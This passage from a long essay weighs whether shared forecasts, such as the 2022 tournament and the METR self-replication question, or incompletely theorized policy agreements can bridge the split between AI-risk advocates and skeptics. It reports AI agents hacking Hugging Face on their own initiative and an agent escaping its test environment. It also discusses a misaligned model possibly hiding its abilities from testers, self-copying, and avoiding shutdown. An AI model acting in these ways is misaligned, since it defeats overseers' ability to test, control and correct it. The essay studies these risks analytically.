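If they refused, Isch and colleagues would advise recruiting less prominent people who share their views, since those people have less to lose. It would also be sensible to copy Kahneman and Klein by asking *when* agents stay within their limits, because both sides can be partly right about that.

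## Can shared forecasting settle the dispute?

Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can each predict what will happen by 2030 and then see who was right. If one of them keeps getting the near future right, the other has some reason to trust them about the rest of the century. This works only if their predictions for the next few years differ and the results would affect how dangerous they think AI is. Researchers have found plenty of questions about AI that will get a clear answer, but very few that meet both conditions.

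### Agreement about the near future

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons, biological threats and the other dangers in the tournament, but the difference was much larger for AI.

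Neither group persuaded the other much. One group was eight times as worried as the other, but its members mostly didn't predict much faster progress. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction. People who looked for near-term disagreements between the camps at a 2025 workshop also found few.

When both groups make the same prediction, the result gives no reason to believe one over the other about 2100. They disagreed somewhat about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the experts' forecast was about five years too late and the superforecasters' was about ten.

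In a paper released in September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked how the tournament's short-range forecasts had turned out. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* mentions one of the paper's results, that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects), and QuaLITY (a test of understanding long texts).

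This slightly favors the more worried group, at least on the Olympiad. But both groups were wrong in the same direction, and being off by five years rather than ten on a mathematics contest is weak evidence about whether a very capable system would turn against people.

### How much would an answer teach you?

In the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration between concerned and skeptical participants, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for better questions. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour.

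For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen, usually by 2030, and the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. Together with their current estimate of that risk, these two numbers determine their estimate if the event doesn't happen. For example, Riley (all names are aliases), a concerned participant, put the current risk at 30 percent. Riley gave one event a 55 percent chance and put the risk at 35 percent if it happened. Riley's estimate if it didn't happen therefore had to be (0.30 − 0.55 × 0.35) / 0.45, or 23.89 percent.

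The event would occur if ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project concluded by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make effective plans to copy themselves, can effectively acquire resources, and can avoid being switched off "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues use "value of information" to mean how far someone should expect an answer to move their own estimate. Their formula starts from a standard measure of the distance between an old probability q and a new one p, with logarithms to base 10:

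D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If p and q are the same, D is zero, and it grows as they move apart. The researchers chose logarithms because many participants gave very low estimates, and they thought a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a rise from 15 to 18. If C is the event and U is the catastrophe, then:

Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

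For Riley, this is 0.55 × 0.00251 + 0.45 × 0.00403, or about 0.0032. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compare it with the value of asking an oracle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The oracle's answer would be worth 0.265 to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, so the METR question is worth about 1.2 percent as much to Riley.

A skeptic called Flint put the current risk at 1.10 percent and the chance of the METR finding at 1 percent. Flint's risk estimate would rise to 1.30 percent with the finding and stay at about 1.10 percent without it. The value of the question to Flint is 0.00000076, less than 1/4,000 of its value to Riley.

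Such a small number can result from a low starting forecast as well as from stubbornness. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will ever raise it above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent forecast already contributes 0.1 percent to their current one. On a call, one skeptic guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realized that their forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

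### Riley and Flint

An answer can teach one person a lot without bringing them any closer to someone else. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate a "value of discrimination", which is how far an answer should narrow the gap between two people. They measure the gap between estimates a and b by adding the distance in both directions:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

This comes out as the difference between the two estimates multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, so both kinds of gap count. Then:

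Value of discrimination = G now − [w × G if C + (1 − w) × G if not C]

The weight w is a compromise between Riley's and Flint's probabilities for the event. The researchers multiply the two people's odds, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability. Riley's odds are 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, and Flint's are 0.01 / 0.99, or 0.0101. The square root of their product is 0.111, which makes w 10 percent.

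| | Riley's risk estimate | Flint's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points | Gap on the logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 1.10% | 28.9 | 0.458 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 35% | 1.30% | 33.7 | 0.543 |
| If it doesn't | 23.89% | 1.10% | 22.8 | 0.331 |

If METR makes the finding, both become more worried, but Riley's worry increases more, so the gap widens on either measure. The gap narrows only if METR doesn't make the finding and Riley becomes less worried. The question still counts as a good "convergent crux" for this pair because the expected gap afterwards is 0.1 × 0.543 + 0.9 × 0.331, or 0.352, which is 23 percent smaller than the original 0.458.

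The question scores well because the formula gives the event only a 10 percent probability, so the outcome in which Riley relaxes gets 90 percent of the weight. The logarithms aren't the reason, since the gap in percentage points also shrinks with the same weights, from 28.9 to about 23.9.

Riley would disagree. At Riley's own 55 percent, the expected gap is 0.55 × 33.7 + 0.45 × 22.8, or about 28.8 points, almost the same as now. The gap barely changes because someone who reasons consistently can't expect to become less worried on average. If Riley did expect that, they should lower their estimate today. Nearly all the convergence comes from assuming that Riley is too confident the event will happen. If 55 percent is right, answering the question would barely narrow the gap on average.

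The METR question was still the study's best question for bringing the groups together. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 had the longer or shorter version of it as the question expected to narrow their disagreement most. The median pair was Blake, a skeptic at 0.20 percent, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9 percent. The question is expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point.

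Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with two imaginary forecasters. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Alice gives a 1 percent chance that AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030, and Bob gives a 44 percent chance. Both say that extinction is 90 percent likely if the growth happens and very unlikely if it doesn't, so almost all of their disagreement will disappear once they know in 2030 whether it happened.

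Alice and Bob have a policy disagreement in Schön and Rein's sense, since they differ only about a fact they can look up later. For the median pair, no question came close to settling the disagreement in this way, as we would expect if the two groups' frames differ. This doesn't prove that they do, because 2030 may be too early to provide much evidence about 2100, and someone may yet think of a better question.

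### When a "yes" means different things

The answers to some forecasting questions should widen disagreement. The largest expected increase came from the question of whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley would drop from 30 percent to 15 if they did and rise to 33.8 if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't move at all and thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds. On the study's measure, the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows by about 10 percent.

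Alice and Bob agree on a shared signal, but the participants had no such agreement about explosive growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance of growth above 15 percent in a single year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2 percent. Every skeptic gave a lower number than every concerned participant. The participants also couldn't agree on whether such growth would be good or bad news, which makes it a less than ideal test despite the wide gap in forecasts.

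Two of the concerned participants read the question very differently. Vincent put the risk at 60 percent if the growth happens and 13.9 percent if it doesn't, since AI that can transform an economy probably has a lot in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella put it at 1 percent if the growth happens and 19.8 percent if it doesn't. Much of the difference comes from one clause in the rules for settling the question, which excludes anything produced by AI that people don't control. Stella had read these rules, under which the growth counts only if people have learned to control very powerful AI.

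The METR question causes a similar problem within each camp. Kim, a skeptic at 0.02 percent, would go up to 5 percent if evaluators reported these abilities, reasoning that a self-copying AI is frightening even if most AI is safe. Ume, a concerned participant at 60 percent, would go down to 3 percent, below Kim's revised estimate. Ume thought that a misaligned system clever enough to do all this would hide its abilities, so one that openly shows them to testers is probably aligned.

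People may also picture different events when they read the same words. A worried person who reads that an AI has resisted being shut down may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may imagine something that barely meets the definition. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that these two people might react the same way to an actual incident. Better wording would reduce this problem but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

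The estimates were rather shaky. The researchers asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37 percent when they had ten minutes to answer and 17 percent when they had an hour. Judging by the quick estimate, the disasters were among the most alarming things that could happen. Judging by the slower one, they were mildly reassuring, perhaps because they would make governments act. Individual estimates in the hour-long version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

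People may also update their estimates differently than they said they would. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public were paying attention.

### What has been answered so far

Most of the study's questions run until 2030, but one already seems to have an answer. The question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving an open problem from the mathematician David Hilbert's 1900 list, an open Millennium Prize problem (each carries a million-dollar reward), or the Collatz conjecture. An AI system would count as responsible if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that somebody had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

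The Riemann hypothesis, now proved with Claude's help, is on both lists. The Navier-Stokes problem, which an OpenAI model solved, is another of the Millennium problems. The answer is therefore yes, more than three years before the deadline, unless the panel takes a very strict view of what counts as a key piece.

In 2023, the median concerned participant gave this a 10 percent chance and the median skeptic 20 percent. The skeptics therefore did slightly better on this question about how capable AI would soon become. But neither answer to the question would have changed the median skeptic's estimate of the risk. For the median concerned participant, learning the answer had about 0.3 percent of the value of knowing for certain whether the feared outcome would happen.

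Kahneman and Treisman made excuses after the fact, but it would be unfair to accuse a skeptic who is unmoved by an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis of doing the same, because most skeptics said in advance that this result wouldn't matter to them. A proof about prime numbers is irrelevant to anyone who doubts that an AI would want to kill people or could manage it.

The table compares this question with four others that recent events bear on. The percentages are each group's median 2023 estimate of the chance that the event will happen by 2030.

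| Event | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving one of the listed mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Happened, subject to the panel |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | Open; the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models in August |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguable |
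| METR or a similar project finds that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Open |
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Has not happened |

The two groups disagreed sharply about whether the government would require testing. Forecasters look for near-term disagreements like this, but this one was useless as a crux because the median person in each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk.

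The question about disabling an AI system is more interesting, because it was among the five that skeptics would learn most from. It counts hacking that an AI does on its own initiative as power-seeking, and OpenAI's agents arguably did that when they attacked Hugging Face. But the developer also has to try to disable or destroy the system, and people could disagree about whether ending a test run counts. They could also argue that agents in a hacking test are doing what their developer built them to do, which would roughly repeat the disagreement between Amodei and Newport.

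The same attacks don't resolve the METR question, because breaking into a company's computers is only part of what it requires. An evaluator also has to find that models can copy themselves onto those computers and stay there while their developer tries to switch them off.

The researchers asked about each event separately, never about several happening together, and that gap matters more now than it did in 2023. A skeptic might reasonably ignore a mathematical proof, an unwanted cyberattack or a sudden acceleration in AI research on its own, but be much more worried by all three in the same year. Going back to the original 22 participants would be a cheap way to find out.

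### A panel that keeps being early and late

Since the summer of 2025, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance is the same every year for 15 years, that comes to about 6 percent a year, so a "yes" within the first year or two should have been quite surprising, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

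Forecasts of AI coding scores have also been too low. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

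A reader's comment on that post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent means five solved. Earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three different problems. Still, the experts were forecasting the best single model's score, and they expected it to take five years to reach that level.

The panel's forecasts of AI time horizons have also gone out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. Respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, three days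 before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The median expert expected AI to reach a task length of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from about three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. If task length doubles every three to four months, as it has for tasks that AI completes half the time, AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

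The panel still thinks that much broader abilities are a long way off. The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

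A holder of the normal-technology view could reasonably defend these dates despite the misses on benchmarks, because a system that beats professionals in *every* office job must handle the awkward tasks that benchmarks leave out. But the panel has underestimated the pace of progress on several of the questions that can already be checked, and its long-range dates come from many of the same people. It would be sensible to trust those dates a bit less and to give more weight to the panelists whose short-range forecasts were best, an approach the institute plans to examine.

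### Do earlier dates change anyone's mind about the danger?

The AI Futures Project has moved much further than the panel. In an update on November 10, 2026, all its authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

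Their date is more than two decades earlier than the panel's, but the two dates are for slightly different milestones. An AI that can replace researchers inside one company doesn't have to be commercially available, cheap or good at every office job. The panel also answered before the summer's incidents and the autumn's results.

Earlier dates for the arrival of very capable AI have little effect by themselves on estimates of the risk by 2100, because both groups in the 2023 study already thought such AI was about 90 percent likely this century. If the risk comes only from such AI and both groups became certain it was coming this century, the skeptics' estimate should rise from 0.12 percent to about 0.13, and the concerned group's from 20 percent to a little over 22. Dates matter much more if they change how dangerous the AI would be, for instance by leaving researchers less time to learn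 how to align it.

Some skeptics did depend more heavily on late dates. James told the researchers that his view would be substantially different if the question were about the next few centuries, because it would take time to build such a system, more time for it to become misaligned, and still more for it to kill everyone. If AI beats top experts at virtually everything by 2028, people who reason like James would lose one of their main reasons for calm.

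The panel's answers suggest that little of this has happened so far. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups now assign almost the same probabilities to the top levels. But people can clearly expect a bigger impact and still expect it to be good, since 57.5 percent of the experts and 69.8 percent of the superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives no estimate of extinction risk, so it's hard to say whether any of them became more worried.

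Policy views have changed more visibly, at least among a few people. Amodei came to call for a slower pace partly because of the speed of recursive self-improvement, while Narayanan only added a condition to his framework.

Earlier dates can also make people more attached to the policy they already wanted. If superintelligence is a year away, a risk advocate will think governments must act now. An accelerationist who thinks the winner of the race will dominate the century will find it even more reckless to let China catch up during that year. Both could accept the AI Futures Project's update in full and disagree more about what to do than they did before.

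### What a single probability hides

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks that asking for one probability is part of the problem. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he asks how likely a star is on a six-sided die if you have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, and know nothing about the other three.

If you have seen three of a die's six sides and one has a star, you have evidence for a star on only one side in six, but as many as four sides could have one. You could estimate the probability of rolling a star as one in three, using only the sides you have seen. Lohn instead uses two numbers. He calls 1/6 your Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, meaning what remains after you remove the evidence against it. The gap between the two is your ignorance. If you had seen all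 six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

Most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from a lack of knowledge. Lohn therefore suggests describing someone's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability of catastrophe is then C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

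Lohn applies this to the two groups' initial estimates in the 2023 study.

| | Evidence for catastrophe (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | about 99.9% |

In this example, the two groups give the evidence for a catastrophe the same very low weight. They disagree only about how much reason there is to expect safety and how much is unknown. If the real dispute were like this, more arguments about how AI might kill us would not address the disagreement. Skeptics would need to spell out their reasons for confidence, and risk advocates would need to show why those reasons don't apply.

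The example probably doesn't match the real situation, as Lohn more or less concedes. The concerned group believed they had positive reasons to expect disaster, such as the many species that died out after humans arrived, so their C was presumably much higher than the skeptics'. The invented numbers are also rather odd. Someone with an ignorance of 0.998 claims to know 0.2 percent of what matters, and a tiny change in either of the first two numbers would move their probability from 25 to 50 percent. Their 25 percent hardly counts as an estimate. That may be a good reason to ask forecasters about their ignorance, because a policymaker who hears "25 percent" can't tell whether it came from someone like this.

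The method's results also depend on the rule used to combine experts' views. In Lohn's example, one expert assigns 15 percent of their belief to catastrophe, another assigns 20 percent, and both assign the rest to safety. The combined Plausibility of catastrophe is about 4 percent under one standard rule and 32 percent under another, because the second rule treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance. Lohn admits that no rule is always right and that some produce paradoxes. People also have much less practice at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probabilities, and nobody can check either against a record of past AI catastrophes.

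Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on choosing a rule. Policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, that it won't. The panel could add both questions to one of its monthly surveys. We would then know whether a forecaster who says 1 percent has good reasons to expect safety or just hasn't seen good reasons to expect disaster.

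## Can the sides agree on policy without agreeing on what AI is?

Before any forecast shows who is right about superintelligence, governments will probably have to decide whether to audit AI companies. People who disagree about what AI is may still support the same audit, each for their own reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. It requires less of people than frame reflection because they don't have to examine their own frame or anyone else's.

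### One rule, several reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that judges who disagree about justice manage to decide cases together by agreeing on the result and a narrow reason for it, without settling their larger disagreement. Legislators can do the same. Three of them might vote for a law protecting endangered species because one believes people have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant contains a medicine.

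The United States Sentencing Commission faced a harder case when its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had been giving.

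Sunstein thinks agreements like this make losing easier to bear. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has rejected their whole outlook and they may win next time.

He also accepts that people can agree on a bad rule, and that it is right to challenge someone's deepest commitments when they rest on a demonstrable error of fact. The second limit matters for AI because the dispute is mostly about how AI works and what it will do. A commission can ignore the purpose of punishment indefinitely, but ignoring whether an AI will resist being switched off would be much riskier, especially if researchers could find out.

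In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to the split in AI policy between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers. They think an incompletely theorized agreement suits a dispute that looks intractable for now but includes practical problems that can't wait. For example, both groups could support limits on technology that lets governments shape what citizens see and believe. The first group would want to protect people from manipulation today, and the second to stop one generation from imposing its values on all later ones.

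Stix and Maas's best precedent comes from arms control. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists opposed missile defense systems. The group continued to agree closely on concrete policy goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit the group with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

Both groups in *Bridging the Gap* wanted governments to do something about AI, and Stix and Maas admit to assuming the matter is urgent. Accelerationists mostly want governments to do less, so they are a harder test of whether the sides can agree on policy.

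### Two days looking for a disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", attended, as did Sayash Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They later wrote that they "were all quite surprised when the effort failed."

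Carlini then assembled a group of authors that included Narayanan and Larsen's co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with them, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in Asterisk in November 2025, two months after Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Alexander was talking past them.

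They agreed on a fairly long list of policies. Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should examine a system during training as well as at the end. Whistleblowers need stronger legal protection, and governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing. Nobody should give today's AIs autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.

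They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AIs rapidly improve themselves without the public knowing. The table shows how their reasons differ.

| Shared position | "AI 2027" authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in alignment research | Other ways of controlling AI will fail as it becomes superhuman | Alignment helps, but other controls will do much of the work |
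| Keep AI out of critical systems | Nobody can yet show that an AI is safe enough to be trusted with them | The limits on an AI's power should lie outside the AI |
| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | Automated research will probably bring very rapid gains | Bottlenecks will probably prevent one, but openness is useful anyway |

Even where the two camps agree about "current AIs", they could disagree about a system that passes every test in 2032. "AI 2027" suggests that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AIs once researchers have rigorously shown that those AIs are aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to be one of the main jobs left for people.

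The two groups remained furthest apart on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. The "AI 2027" team thought companies would more likely than not build it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop it solely in a lab, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

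But Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This may be more valuable than their support for audits, because people in this dispute rarely say in advance what would prove them wrong.

### A prediction both sides got wrong

The authors also jointly predicted that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. People would still do most of the work, strong AGI probably wouldn't exist, and AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science".

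The prediction about science failed in less than a year. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. That was the Navier-Stokes problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. Objecting that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problems, is the kind of excuse that Kahneman found people invent only once they know the result. Anyone who had expected these proofs in 2025 would have worded the prediction differently.

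The authors also expected that before strong AGI, AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods, which is hard to reconcile with an 88-hour solution to a famous problem. They thought that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the company's recent speedup to AI, though people could argue about whether that speedup is dramatic.

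The prediction about jobs has held up much better. According to an earlier post on Noahpinion, economics writer Noah Smith's newsletter, most people use AI every day but still commute, sit at a computer and collect a paycheck. Narayanan points out that many software companies still need people even though AI now writes nearly all their code.

In their forecasts about science, both camps misjudged how soon AI would go from answering exam questions to doing original research. This shared mistake shows that a forecast isn't especially reliable just because opponents agree on it, but it doesn't show that either camp was right.

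The policies mostly still make sense if AI improves faster than expected. Whistleblowers need protection whether AI makes discoveries in 2026 or 2036, and audits matter more if progress is faster. But governments may have less time than assumed to hire experts and train auditors.

The camps have also lost some of the common ground that surprised them in 2025. In the joint article, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, so they only barely agreed that it wouldn't arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier, while Narayanan doesn't think an intelligence explosion is close. If the two camps held the workshop again today, they would probably soon find a near-term disagreement.

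Stix and Maas warned that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle, because people who set a disagreement aside may not notice which events would bring it back.

### Where the agreement stops

Nothing in the joint article would require a company to slow down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a second essay on pacing, in which Amodei went further. He wants a federal law with at least five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The law would also pace the development of the most advanced AI and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

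The first three elements are close to what the joint article recommends. The last two restrict development, which Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to want. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that policy should focus on how people deploy AI, so a pause would direct a lot of political effort at the stage they think matters least.

An accelerationist would lose much more from a pause, because delay is the harm they most want to avoid. Sunstein's point that losers may win next time also offers them little comfort. If they are right about cures, a later victory won't bring back the patients who died during the pause. Risk advocates have a similar problem, because humanity may not survive to reconsider the decision if they are right and lose the argument.

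Even accelerationists who support pacing, as Rao does, would probably drop it if it delayed advanced AI. Many risk advocates would see that delay as a sign that pacing had started to work.

Less demanding measures can attract wider support. Amodei wants any new law to leave existing product liability intact. Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", strongly agrees. David Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process, so he would presumably not object. The three disagree about whether liability is enough, but Congress could protect it without settling that question.

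The sides would still disagree over whether the same bill should let states pass stricter rules on the most advanced AI. Amodei and Mowshowitz want states to have that freedom, while the accelerationist network Leading the Future wants a single national standard.

### Two labs try to agree on a limit

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules because otherwise the cautious ones fall behind. They say OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September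 when it paused work on its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

Loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity = e^loss

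A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, and a better model that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a *minimum* perplexity, and a company could go below it only after showing that it has adequate safeguards.

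OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future* can appeal to people with very different frames. It opens with the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, so an accelerationist can approve of the case for building and a risk advocate can approve of the case for limits.

EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman agree it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI, but differ on the risks and safeguards.

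But they have agreed on very little that a company would have to do. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. OpenAI's proposal is mostly abstract. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the proposal doesn't yet rule anything out because the limit can move and has no starting point.

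Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

Companies train a model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text, and loss measures only this stage. In the second, reinforcement learning teaches it to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. Kaplan objects that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit could put its effort into the second stage instead.

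In Schön and Rein's terms, OpenAI and Anthropic have a policy disagreement. Both say they want a limit, and they can compare their data to see how closely loss tracks dangerous abilities. This makes agreement more likely. But the exchange is a weak test of Sunstein's idea, because the two companies already describe the problem in much the same way.

### Does policy depend on an intelligence explosion?

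Smith says almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right way to frame AI safety.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short chunks of research, and that each increase in its ability should speed up research by less than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the one before. Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern as mathematics, because in both fields AI can check its answers and practice thousands of times. If Patel is right, the failed prediction about science was an early warning about the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

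Smith is right that a lot of policy doesn't require agreement on what AI is. Australia's Medicare portal needs better security whether or not AIs are about to redesign themselves, and an auditor can look for dangerous behavior in either case. But the question matters a great deal for the most expensive measures. A two-year pause is much easier to justify if an intelligence explosion might otherwise happen in that time.

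In an earlier post on Noahpinion, Smith even said that we had already entered the explosion and that not much had changed. That would reassure Narayanan and Kapoor much more than it would reassure a risk advocate who expects the crisis to begin inside a lab.

Despite these differences, the two camps have moved closer on one policy, restricting "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AIs run the whole research process in a closed loop. Narayanan thinks people should stay involved at enough points in AI research to keep control of it, though they don't need to supervise every task. Full recursive self-improvement could end that control, and he considers it a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. Kaplan also says we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because nobody can be sure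 that the AIs are aligned.

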